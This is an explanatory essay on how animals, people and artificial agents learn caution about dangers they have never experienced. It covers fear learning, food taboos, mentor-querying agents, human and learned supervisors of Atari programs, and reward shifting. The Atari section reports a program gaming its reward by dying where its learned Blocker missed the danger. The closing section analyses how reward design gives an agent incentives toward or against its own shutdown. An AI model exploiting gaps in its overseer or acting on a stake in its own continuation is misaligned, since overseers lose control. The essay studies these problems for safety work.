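People can also learn from words. In 2004, Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared three ways of learning to fear a face. One group received shocks when the face appeared, another watched a film of someone else receiving them, and the third was only told to expect between one and three shocks with that face. Afterwards, all three groups sweated more when they saw that face than when they saw another one.

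When the researchers showed the face too briefly for people to notice it, those who had received the shocks or watched someone else receive them still reacted, but those who had only been told about the shocks did not. A verbal warning may therefore work only if people consciously recognise what they were warned about.

Words have a large advantage, though, because they can describe a danger that is not present and that neither the speaker nor the listener has ever encountered. The decorator with the metal ladder probably knows about power lines because somebody told her. Instructions can change what people do as well as how much they sweat. In a 2012 experiment by Dymond and colleagues, people who were told how to avoid a shock did so as often as people who learned from experience.

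A warning can also strengthen the effect of a later mild harm. Field and Storksen-Coulson gave children aged 6 to 8 threatening information about an unfamiliar animal, then arranged a bad experience with either that animal or another one. The bad experience had a stronger effect if the children had already heard that the animal was dangerous.

### Fish taboos in Fiji

A group can keep a warning long after everyone has forgotten the harm behind it. Some large reef fish and other sea animals around Fiji accumulate ciguatera toxins, which come from microscopic algae and survive cooking. People can't see or taste the toxins, and one barracuda may be poisonous when the last was not, so it is hard to learn from a few meals which species to avoid.

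In *The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (2010), the anthropologists Joseph and Natalie Henrich describe food taboos for pregnant and breastfeeding women on Yasawa Island. The taboos mostly cover the most toxic species, such as moray eels and barracuda. The Henrichs estimate that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding, so a 10% chance would fall to 7% and 4%, respectively.

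Women learn the taboos from their families and from people with high standing in the village. They don't need to know about the toxins for the taboos to protect them. A woman who believes that eating shark will give her baby rough skin avoids the toxin just as well as one who knows about ciguatera.

### Warnings that nobody tests

The Henrichs also found some taboos with no apparent benefit. Such taboos can last because the women who follow them never find out that the food is safe. This is the hot stove effect again, but it can last much longer in a group because a mistaken taboo passes to people who never had the original bad experience.

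An occasional rule-breaker would not correct the mistake quickly. Suppose a village has 20 pregnancies a year, and in 1% of them the woman eats one meal of a forbidden fish that is in fact harmless. That is one meal every five years. One uneventful meal proves little, because even a toxic species is often safe to eat. To rule out, with 95% confidence, that one meal in ten is poisonous, the village would need to record 29 uneventful meals, which would take about 145 years.

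A false reassurance is easier to discover than a false warning. If a village wrongly believes that a fish is safe, people eat it and some fall ill. A group that learns only from its own experience therefore tends to accumulate false warnings, unless it tests them on purpose or understands why certain foods are dangerous.

Keeping a few useless taboos may still be sensible. If a woman can't tell which of ten fish taboos is the useful one, she may lose little by avoiding all ten fish for two years, provided that she has enough other food. She loses more where food is scarce or the list is long.

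Cook and Mineka's monkeys also learned fear from a false warning, since the snakes were made of rubber. In similar experiments with longer follow-ups, monkeys were still afraid three months later.

### The chance of getting through every step

Computer scientists have studied the same kind of protection in programs that can ask a mentor for help, such as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. If the mentor is always available, the agent can stay safe by asking every time, but it learns nothing useful. Researchers therefore want an agent that asks less and less often and still stays about as safe as its mentor.

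In the 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, the agent faces a series of situations and must either choose an action or ask. Let μ(t) be its chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, if none has happened yet. Its chance of getting through all T steps is

μ(1) × μ(2) × … × μ(T)

A small risk at each step can add up to a large one. An agent with a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has about a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To have a 99% chance over the same 1,000 steps, it would need a chance of about 0.99999 at each step.

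The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps minus the agent's own chance. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes μ, and it learns what the mentor would do only when it asks.

One question is enough to solve the Heaven or Hell problem, because the answer tells the agent which action leads to Heaven. Most problems involve many different situations, so the agent needs a way to apply one answer to others. The model therefore assumes local generalisation, which means that using one situation's answer in another reduces safety by at most L times the distance between them.

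### Why rare questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with that assumption, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps can have regret approaching 1 in the worst case. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would almost certainly have avoided.

Their proof uses a world in which answers are of little use elsewhere. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. The line from 0 to 1 consists of many equal sections. Within each section, one action is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, especially near the middle of the section. Which action is safe can change from one section to the next in any pattern, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

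Suppose there are 10,000 sections and L is 1. Local generalisation then limits the risk of a wrong action to 1 in 20,000 at the middle of a section, and about 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that faces a million situations and asks about 1,000 of them will learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, and it will be wrong about half the time, making about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to survive.

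An agent that asked once in each section would be safe, and its 10,000 questions would take up only 1% of the steps. But the theorem covers the worst case. If the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks towards zero, some possible world has enough sections to make the agent fail, however it spaces out its questions. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the situations in advance.

The result depends on how irregular the mentor's behaviour can be. A real doctor's decisions are unlikely to switch back and forth 10,000 times as a patient's temperature rises. If the agent can assume some regularity, it learns more from each answer.

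### Acting alone in familiar situations

In their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a rule from a set the agent knows, and that this set is simple enough to learn. One measure of the set's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a rule to fit every possible combination of answers.

For example, suppose a doctor gives a drug to every patient whose temperature is above some cutoff, and the agent knows everything except the cutoff. Any one patient might or might not get the drug, but no cutoff would give it to a patient at 38 degrees and not to one at 39, so the VC dimension is 1. If the doctor treats the patient at 38 degrees, the agent knows to treat everyone warmer. In the world with many sections, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

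The agent starts with a finite list of rules that closely approximates the set and gives each rule the same weight. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor as a spot check, and reduces the weight of rules that would have chosen a different action.
2. If there is no spot check, it picks a rule at random, with heavier rules more likely, and looks at the action that the rule recommends.
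3. It finds the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
4. If even that situation is too different from the present one, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and remembers it.
5. Otherwise it takes the recommended action by itself.

After a spot check, the agent uses a rule from its list that best matches the mentor's answer, then makes the same comparison with past situations.

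The agent can still make mistakes, but the spot checks keep them rare, and the comparison with past situations keeps the extra risk from each one small. If the mentor chose the same action in a situation within distance ε, local generalisation limits the extra risk to L × ε. If the agent makes 500 such mistakes, each with an extra risk of at most 1 in 100,000, its total chance of catastrophe rises by at most about 0.5 percentage points.

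For a longer job, the agent uses a stricter definition of "familiar", so that the total risk doesn't grow with the number of steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that its regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as the number of steps grows. For some sets of rules, including the temperature cutoffs, the proof requires that the situations not be concentrated on a few specially chosen cases. Sets of rules that are simple by a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, don't need this requirement.

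The guarantee becomes weak when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. In the 2025 version by Plaut and colleagues, the limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is how many numbers describe each situation. Ignoring the constants in the formula, this gives the following for a million steps:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Limit on the share of steps with a question |
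|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten numbers, the limit would fall to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. This is an upper limit, so an agent might ask far less often in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this. An agent that starts with no data has to cover the whole space of situations with questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

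### Earning a reward as well

An agent must do more than avoid catastrophe to be useful. A surgical robot could avoid harmful cuts by never moving, but then it could not operate on anyone. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world with irreversible actions and no second attempt, while asking for help less and less often.

The answer in the 2025 paper is yes, under similar assumptions. The paper measures regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent in Hell therefore has nearly the largest possible regret if the mentor would have gone to Heaven.

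An agent that is safe enough for the earlier model also earns a high reward without any changes. It can earn less than the mentor by getting into worse situations, or by acting worse in the same situation. Local generalisation keeps the loss from worse actions small. For worse situations, the proof relies on the agent never seeing its chances of catastrophe. The agent's behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the safety guarantee must hold for every definition that fits the assumptions. The proof can use a definition that counts drifting away from the situations the mentor would have reached as a catastrophe.

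The total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the limit on the agent's total extra risk over all the steps. If that limit is 0.002 over 1,000 steps and each step is worth up to 1 point, the agent earns at most about 2 points less than the mentor.

### Humans who blocked an Atari player

Another approach is for a person to watch the agent and intervene, so that the agent doesn't have to know when to ask. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Trial without Error* with programs learning to play Atari video games. Dying in a game harms nobody, so the researchers chose an event in each game to count as a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

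For the first 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame as a program played a slowed-down game. If the program was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher replaced its action with a safe one and gave the program a penalty. The team then used these decisions to train a second program, the Blocker, which took over supervision for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without supervision, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped a program that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

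In Road Runner, supervision reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The program could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level than by playing the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably not learned to recognise danger in that unusual position. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training examples, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to the final 0.0001.

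The experiment also showed why a large penalty can't replace supervision. Some programs received a huge penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked them. They had to cause a catastrophe to experience the penalty, as one would expect. More surprisingly, they never stopped completely. To find out why, the researchers counted how often the supervised Pong program still attempted the forbidden move after long training:

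| How the program chose its moves | Attempts per game while still learning | Attempts per game with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its preferred move | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off the learning reduced the attempts, so the likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Even after the program had mastered Pong, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker therefore had to stay on permanently.

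Human time was the main obstacle to using the method more widely. In Pong, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, the program attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 of these attempts as examples. That comes to about four and a half hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds). But once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

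They also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. A supervisor needs to understand the game much better to notice a mistake hundreds of frames before its consequences.

Later methods differ in who or what decides when to intervene. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes one that lets the supervisor decide when to take over, and another that triggers an intervention when a situation seems new or risky. Most such systems still rely on a person to watch, choose the moment and supply the correction. The paper proposes giving these jobs to a second program that learns alongside the robot, with a person as backup.

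### What the mentor has to know

The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues are limited by how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, an agent that matches it perfectly has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The 2024 paper suggests that people should perhaps avoid an application if they can't find a mentor for it that is nearly safe.

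A mentor may know about a harm only because other people have suffered it. Surgeons know about fatal cuts because patients have died of them, and the villagers in Fiji may have their taboos because people fell ill. If nobody has ever suffered a harm, a mentor can offer only theory or foresight. If the mentor is wrong, the agent will repeat the mentor's mistake no matter how often it asks.

The agent can inherit needless caution too. Like the women who follow a useless taboo, it has no reason to try an action that its mentor always avoids. But Kosoy showed in 2019 that if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can eventually do as well as possible, even if the mentor does not. This result assumes a limited number of situations and of hypotheses about the world.

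### What the learner has to recognise

Even a good mentor can't help an agent that doesn't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs to measure how similar two situations are, and they acknowledge that this amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

They give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide. Normally the risk of cancer would be about the same for both. But if the risk rose sharply above 3 millimetres, an agent that compared only the sizes would treat the second spot as familiar when it should ask for help. The agent would need a measure of similarity that put the two spots far apart, and choosing such a measure requires some knowledge of which differences are dangerous.

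Even a good detector may not be enough. If an agent meets 10,000 unfamiliar situations and recognises 99% of them, it will guess in the other 100. If each guess has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, its chance of avoiding one is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The missed cases may not be random either. The Road Runner program gained points by dying where the Blocker did not recognise the danger, so its training led it towards the Blocker's mistakes.

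Asking also takes time. The model assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, which is realistic for a doctor reading an X-ray but not for a driver who has half a second to brake. A mentor may also be unavailable. For such cases, Plaut and colleagues would like agents to learn from bad but survivable experiences, as someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards. Their model does not yet include this.

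## Must caution be felt?

Food poisoning makes people miserable as well as careful, so it is natural to suppose that the misery is what teaches them. With a fatal poison it can't be, which suggests an argument that caution about catastrophes does not require feeling:

1. Anything that protects an agent from a catastrophe has to work before the catastrophe happens.
2. The pain of the damage comes only once the damage has begun.
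3. So that pain does not protect the agent from the catastrophe that causes it.
4. So an agent can be cautious about catastrophes without felt aversion.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Pain can stop a small injury from becoming a large one, as when someone pulls a hand off a hot stove, but it comes too late for someone who touches a high-voltage cable.

The last step goes too far, because a feeling such as fear of the shock may be what stops the decorator from raising her ladder under a power line. Smith's hand-reared motmots had never seen a ringed snake, but they gave alarm calls at the painted model and may well have been afraid. Someone who has never had food poisoning can still find rotten meat disgusting. The argument therefore shows that caution doesn't need the pain of the damage, but leaves open whether it needs fear, dread or disgust beforehand.

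Even if caution must be felt, the knowledge behind it comes from elsewhere. A day-old chick avoids a drop because natural selection made it cautious, and the decorator is cautious because of a world model or somebody's warning. Fear could at most turn what they know into action, and other things can do that too. An agent that calculates the value of a risky action as −9.01 will decline it, and the calculation doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

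The reply is more plausible as a claim about animals and people, whose brains may need a feeling to turn knowledge of a danger into caution. The feeling could matter when the animal learns from a harm, or later, when it acts on what it learned. Most experiments test only one of these possibilities.

### Illness under anaesthesia

David Roll and James Smith had shown that rats can learn to avoid a drink when they are X-rayed hours after drinking it. In 1972 they reported that rats can learn this even while unconscious. They let the rats drink while awake, then anaesthetised them before irradiating them, and the rats still avoided the drink later.

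*Mechanisms of Radiation-Induced Conditioned Taste Aversion Learning* (Rabin and Hunt, 1986) reviews later experiments, using both radiation and lithium chloride, in which the experimenters kept rats under deep surgical anaesthesia for another four to eight hours after treatment. The rats still formed aversions, and Rabin and Hunt find it difficult to see how any experience of illness could have contributed.

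The extra hours of anaesthesia are important because a rat that woke up still feeling ill could learn in the ordinary way. They may not be enough, since some of Smith and Roll's earlier rats learned weakly from X-rays given 12 hours after drinking. Any sickness that remained when the anaesthetic wore off after eight hours could still have caused the learning.

The anaesthetic can also cause an aversion by itself. In one laboratory, rats almost completely stopped drinking a flavoured solution after it was paired once with an anaesthetic dose of ketamine and xylazine. A convincing experiment therefore needs a control group that gets the drink and the anaesthetic but no poison.

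The rats also did not need to be awake between the drink and the illness. *Conditioned taste aversion in anesthetized rats* (Rabin and Rabin, 1986) cites a 1972 experiment in which Paul Rozin and a colleague anaesthetised rats during that interval, which lengthened the delay across which the rats could learn.

Other evidence suggests that nausea may be a side effect of whatever causes the animal to learn. According to Rabin and Hunt, typical experimental doses of radiation have no apparent effect on how rats behave when left alone. Rats also form aversions to flavours paired with amphetamine or morphine, which they will take voluntarily. Some poisons that make them ill produce no aversion. People can also acquire taste aversions without nausea. Experiments with anti-nausea drugs gave conflicting results, and Rabin and Hunt conclude that any effect is marginal at best.

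Damage to the area postrema, a part of the hindbrain that detects toxins and triggers vomiting, disrupted learning from lithium chloride and weakened learning from radiation. Learning therefore seems to require a signal to the brain that something toxic has arrived, whether or not the animal feels sick.

Zimmerman and colleagues make a related point about the mice whose CGRP neurons they stimulated. The flavour cells became active again in step with each burst of stimulation. The researchers took this as a sign that the CGRP neurons drive those cells directly rather than through a slow change in the animal's emotional or bodily state. But these mice were awake, and a burst might have made them feel sick as quickly as it activated the cells, so the timing is evidence only against a slow change.

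The anaesthesia experiments are better evidence, but in all of them the rats were awake when they tasted the drink again. Even if the rats felt nothing while they learned, the drink may have disgusted them at the test, and that disgust may have stopped them drinking it.

### Snails, worms and spinal cords

Aversion learning also occurs in animals that seem less likely to feel anything. *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* (Nakai, Totani and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments on the pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis*. Sugar normally makes the snail bite, while potassium chloride, which tastes bitter to people, makes it withdraw its whole body. After experimenters pair the two a few times, the snail stops biting at sugar for at least a month.

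About 40% of snails learned from a single pairing of sugar with potassium chloride. A snail counted as having learned if it bit no more than once a minute when it tasted sugar. This is a fairly generous test, because a snail opens its mouth about once a minute anyway. Snails could also learn when the potassium chloride came minutes after the sugar.

The order of the two solutions matters. In *FOXO in Lymnaea*, a study of the genes involved in the snails' memory, two groups of 28 and 19 snails got sugar before potassium chloride ten times and later bit less at sugar. Snails that got the solutions in the reverse order did not. If potassium chloride alone had made the snails less willing to feed, the order should not have mattered.

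Nakai and colleagues say that snails are hard to compare with mammals mainly because anything like nausea is hard to observe in a snail. The potassium chloride also differs from a poison that acts after a meal, because the snail withdraws from it at once. The snail's learning may therefore be closer to a rat's fear of shock than to its aversion to a food after illness.

Simpler animals also learn from infection. In 2005 Yun Zhang, Hang Lu and Cornelia Bargmann reported that the roundworm *C. elegans*, which usually has 302 neurons, learns to avoid the smell of harmful bacteria after feeding on them for a few hours.

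Worms can learn aversions, but this shows that aversion learning needs no feeling only if worms feel nothing, which is part of what is in dispute. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on whether fish feel pain, try to avoid this problem by starting from cases that most researchers would agree are unfelt. They look at plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords disconnected from the brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum, and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus.

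These cases include learning that one stimulus predicts another, sometimes across a gap in time, and learning simple actions from their results. In one experiment, researchers cut rats' spinal cords and shocked one hind leg whenever it dropped below a certain height. The leg came to stay up, but this didn't happen in other rats that got the same shocks regardless of where the leg was.

Mason and Lavery conclude that such learning is no evidence that an animal can feel. The evidence from spinal cords is stronger than the evidence from worms, because people with a severed cord report no pain from a leg that still pulls away from a pinprick. But keeping a leg up during a series of shocks is much simpler than refusing a food days after one illness. Mason and Lavery think some kinds of working memory and learning from the results of actions may require feeling, and they propose experiments on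 people to test this.

All these cases also leave open how intact animals learn. If a spinal cord can learn without feeling, that kind of learning doesn't always require feeling, but an intact rat could still rely on feeling to learn.

### Taste aversion as a sign of consciousness

The physiologist Michel Cabanac drew the opposite conclusion from taste aversion. He thought an animal that gives up a food after an illness must find that food less pleasant than before, and so took the aversion as a sign of conscious pleasure and displeasure. In 2004 he and Sylvain Paradis gave lizards and amphibians a new food and then injected them with lithium chloride. The lizards refused the food afterwards, but the amphibians kept eating it.

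Cabanac combined this with other differences. For example, gentle handling raised the heart rate of lizards but not of frogs. He proposed that consciousness first appeared in the common ancestors of reptiles, birds and mammals.

The result with amphibians does not seem to hold for all species. Other researchers had reported in 1981 that American toads learn to avoid prey paired with lithium chloride, and Australian marbled frogs learn to stop attacking young cane toads. An amphibian might also fail to learn for reasons unrelated to consciousness, perhaps because the dose affects it less or because it has a poor sense of taste.

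Pond snails and roundworms also learn to give up a food after a bad experience. If this were enough to show that lizards are conscious, it would show that snails and roundworms are too, and Cabanac's dividing line would be in the wrong place. To defend the line, he would need evidence that the lizards' learning differs from the snails', for instance that the food had come to taste bad to the lizards.

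### Knowing what the cue predicts

Researchers who study people can ask them what they noticed. Much of their work is about whether someone can learn that a cue predicts an outcome without being aware of the connection.

In 1985 the French psychologist Pierre Perruchet played people a tone that came with a puff of air to the eye half the time, at random. He had told them it was random. After several puffs in a row, people thought another puff was less likely, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy, but they blinked more often at the tone. After several tones without a puff, they thought a puff was more likely and blinked less.

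The blinking follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If the expectation V starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, four puffs in a row raise V to about 0.80, and four tones without a puff lower it to about 0.20. The conscious expectation moves the other way, so it is unlikely to produce the blink. The main rival explanation is that a recent puff makes the eyelid more reactive for a while, which would be sensitisation rather than learning.

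Other experiments suggest that awareness is important. *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* describes one in which a picture in one task predicted an air puff in another, an arrangement meant to hide the connection. Many people paid attention to the pictures over many trials without noticing the connection, and they did not blink more at the picture that came before the puff. When the researchers told people about the connection, both awareness and the difference in blinking increased sharply.

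*In the Blink of an Eye*, a study of awareness and fear, describes Robert Clark and Larry Squire's proposal that people must be aware of the connection between a cue and an outcome only when there is a gap between the two. Peter Lovibond and David Shanks were not convinced that people can learn without awareness, whether or not there is a gap. The anaesthetised rats learned across a gap, so not every animal needs awareness to do so.

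Awareness may matter more when people have to choose what to do. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, people could not learn which choices would be rewarded unless they consciously saw the cues. Their hearts slowed after a mistake only when they could see the cues.

None of this settles whether caution must be felt. Perruchet's participants all felt the puff, whatever they expected. People can find something unpleasant without being aware that a tone predicts it, and they can also know about a connection that doesn't bother them. Even conclusive proof of learning without awareness would show only that people can learn without knowing what they have learned.

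### Rats that had to taste the food again

Experiments on how animals decide what to work for give better evidence that feeling plays a role. In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for a new food and then made them ill with lithium chloride. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, they pressed it about as much as rats without an aversion. They pressed less only if they had tasted the food again in the meantime.

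Dickinson has told a similar story about himself. As a young man in Sicily, he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and became ill. The next day he went looking for more watermelon, and he didn't discover that it disgusted him until he tasted it.

The rat still knew that pressing the lever would bring the food, so the P(s′|s,a) in its formula for the value of an action was right. Its V(s′), the value it put on having the food, was out of date. The illness had changed how the rat would react to the taste, but this didn't affect whether it pressed the lever until it had tasted the food and found it unpleasant. Balleine and Dickinson called this incentive learning.

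On this view, feeling is useful because it connects two systems in the brain. One reacts to tastes and poisons, and the other makes plans but has no direct access to what the first has learned. Tasting the food and disliking it passes that information to the planning system.

In 1995 Balleine, Dickinson and a colleague tested this with ondansetron, a drug that doctors use against nausea. Rats later worked harder for a food they had tasted again on the drug than for one they had tasted again without it. We would expect this if the rats had to feel sick to learn that the food was no longer worth having. But the drug blocks receptors that help carry the sickness signal, so it removes the signal as well as any feeling that goes with it.

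Robert Rescorla, who had helped devise the Rescorla–Wagner rule, challenged the finding in 1992. He reported that after a single pairing of food with illness, his rats worked less for the food even before tasting it again. Balleine and Dickinson suggested that two processes might be involved. A strong lithium chloride injection causes pain as well as illness, so a rat might learn that the food signals pain without coming to find the food itself disgusting.

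Rats therefore need to taste the food again only in some circumstances. In those circumstances, incentive learning cannot explain caution about fatal harms, because the rat must eat the food and fall ill, then taste it again before it changes its plans. This is slower than one-trial learning, which already comes too late to prevent a fatal harm.

### Danger and disgust

Independent evidence supports the distinction between a signal for pain and a disgusting food. A rat that dislikes a taste gapes and shakes its head. Researchers can put the liquid straight into the rat's mouth and count these reactions, so they can measure its dislike separately from how much it chooses to drink.

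Dwyer, Gasalla and Lopez (2013) summarise earlier experiments of this kind with lithium chloride, shock and rewarding drugs. In Schier, Hyde and Spector (2019), in *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*, the earlier findings also include rats that had trouble digesting lactose, the sugar in milk:

| What followed the taste | Did rats later consume less? | Did rats show more disgust? |
|---|---|---|
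| Lithium chloride | Yes | Yes |
| Electric shock | Yes | No |
| Lactose indigestion | Yes | No |
| Cocaine or amphetamine | Yes | No |

With enough training, shock reduced drinking about as much as lithium chloride did, so a rat can avoid a taste without finding it disgusting. Schier and colleagues thought the lactose studies were hard to interpret because of their methods, and repeated the comparison with more closely matched groups.

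A rat that shows no disgust may still feel something, such as fear of a taste that was paired with shock. The table is therefore evidence that avoidance doesn't require disgust, but it provides little evidence about whether a rat could avoid the taste while feeling nothing.

Disgust seems to make an aversion harder to correct. According to *Classical Conditioning*, a review of the field, Seligman avoided sauce béarnaise because it had come to taste bad, not because he expected it to make him sick. If his caution had depended only on a prediction, learning that stomach flu had made him sick should have ended it. The sauce was harmless, but this resistance to correction could be an advantage when the danger is real and someone has a strong motive to ignore it.

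### A woman without fear

If people need fear to be careful, someone without it should get into danger. One such woman, known as S.M., has Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare disorder that destroyed her amygdala on both sides of the brain. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a 2026 review, describes her as having a profound absence of fear, with other emotions such as happiness and anger largely intact.

In a study published in 2011, Justin Feinstein and his colleagues tried to frighten a woman who was 44 and had normal intelligence and language, according to *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films. The researchers showed her frightening films and took her to a haunted house and an exotic pet shop, but she reported little or no fear. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, but in the shop she held a snake for several minutes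 and repeatedly asked to touch larger and more dangerous ones, saying she was curious.

She has also been in real danger many times. Once a man held a knife to her throat in a park at night, and the next day she walked through the same park. Other people have threatened her with a gun, and she nearly died in a domestic assault. Some of this was probably because she lived in a high-crime area, but her behaviour in the pet shop fits the idea that she gets into danger partly because she doesn't avoid it.

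The case of S.M. is the best evidence for the reply to the argument from late pain. She knew that snakes can be dangerous, and could say so, but this knowledge did not make her cautious.

It is less clear whether what S.M. lacked was a feeling. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists weaker startle reactions, less sweating before a risky choice, and poor learning from unpleasant events among the effects of damage to the amygdala. In an experiment published in 1995, S.M. saw slides of different colours, one of which came before a blast from a horn. Afterwards she could name that colour, but her skin did not react to it. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events, reacted to the colour but could not say which one came before the horn.

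The damage therefore took away S.M.'s automatic reactions to danger along with the feeling of fear. If the automatic reactions are what protect people, she would be just as exposed even if she felt terrified. To separate their effects, researchers would need someone who has only one of the two.

She may also have kept the capacity for fear. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* describes another patient with a damaged amygdala who expressed a normal range of emotions, and infant monkeys with similar damage that screamed and grimaced more than usual around other monkeys. In 2013 Feinstein's group reported that S.M. panicked when she breathed air with 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. She can apparently feel fear, but not at the sight of a snake or a knife.

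S.M. has some caution. She has lived to middle age and raised children, so other things must partly protect her, perhaps including habits, rules and other people. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### An artificial substitute for pain

The surgeon Paul Brand came close to testing whether an unfelt warning can replace a felt one. He treated people with leprosy, who injure their hands and feet without noticing because the disease damages their nerves. He and a team of engineers fitted gloves and shoes with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light when the pressure became dangerous.

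The patients often ignored the warnings. Someone who wanted to finish turning a stiff screw would hear the signal and carry on. Brand's team then replaced the sound with an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel. This worked better, but patients who wanted to do something that would trigger a shock switched the device off first, and Brand eventually gave up the project.

The shock worked better than the sound, which supports the claim that people need to feel a warning. But although the patients could feel the shock, it still failed because they could turn it off. Ordinary pain is hard to ignore and cannot be turned off. A warning can have both properties without being felt. For example, the Blocker that supervised the Atari programs replaced a forbidden move no matter how much the program would have gained from it, and the program could not turn the Blocker off.

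## What this means for cautious artificial agents

An artificial agent can be cautious about a danger it has never encountered. Its designers can block the dangerous action or assign it a low value before the agent starts to learn. The agent can foresee the harm with a world model or ask a mentor. It can also bring habits it learned by failing many times in a simulator. None of these methods requires a negative reward, because the zero point on a reward scale is often arbitrary.

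### Adding the same amount to every reward

Suppose that an agent's task never ends and its designer adds the same amount c to every reward. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its size, so every value rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 100. Every action gains the same 100 points, so the best policy does not change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) gives the same formula, and *Relative Value Learning* (2026) has a short proof that the agent's preferences between actions stay the same.

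Suppose an agent in an endless task loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 for falling off an edge. If the designer adds 101 to every reward, the agent gets 100 points for a step and 1 for a fall. It now never loses a point, but its best policy still keeps it away from the edge.

Adding the same amount to every reward can still affect how the agent learns. Many programs start by estimating every action's value at zero. If ordinary steps earn −1, a familiar action's estimate sinks towards −100 while an untried action's stays at 0, so the program soon tries the untried one. If ordinary steps earn +1, the familiar action's estimate climbs towards 100 and the program keeps choosing it. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) describes both effects, and in its toy navigation task, subtracting a constant from the rewards greatly sped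 up learning. A designer who wants a cautious learner may therefore do better with rewards that are all positive.

Shifting the rewards amounts to changing the agent's prior. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Wiewiora's result that a broad class of changes to the rewards has the same effect as changing the agent's starting estimates. For example, adding 1 to every reward is like leaving the rewards alone and starting every estimate at −100. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the behaviour is identical only if the agent's choices depend on the differences between its estimates.

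### When the task can end

The argument fails if the agent can stop the rewards. Suppose it can either continue and receive a reward of −0.5 per step, or shut itself down and receive a reward of 0, with no rewards after that.

| Rewards | Value of carrying on | Value of shutting down |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −50 | 0 |
| 1 added to each reward | 50 | 1 |
| 1 added to each step, even after shutdown | 50 | 100 |

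With the original rewards, the agent should shut down. After the designer adds 1 to each reward, it should carry on, because shutting down would end its supply of extra points. In the last row, an agent that shuts down also receives the points it would otherwise miss, which restores the original ranking. The usual remedy in research on changing rewards has the same effect.

Penalties can make an agent less careful to avoid its own destruction. If it loses points at every step and destruction stops the losses, being destroyed may give it the highest score it can get.

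An agent with only positive rewards has the opposite incentive. Suppose it earns 1 point per step, so its future is worth 100. A shortcut would earn it 5 points, but with a 10% chance of destroying it. If it survives, it goes back to earning 1 point per step. The shortcut is worth

5 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 100 = 94.1

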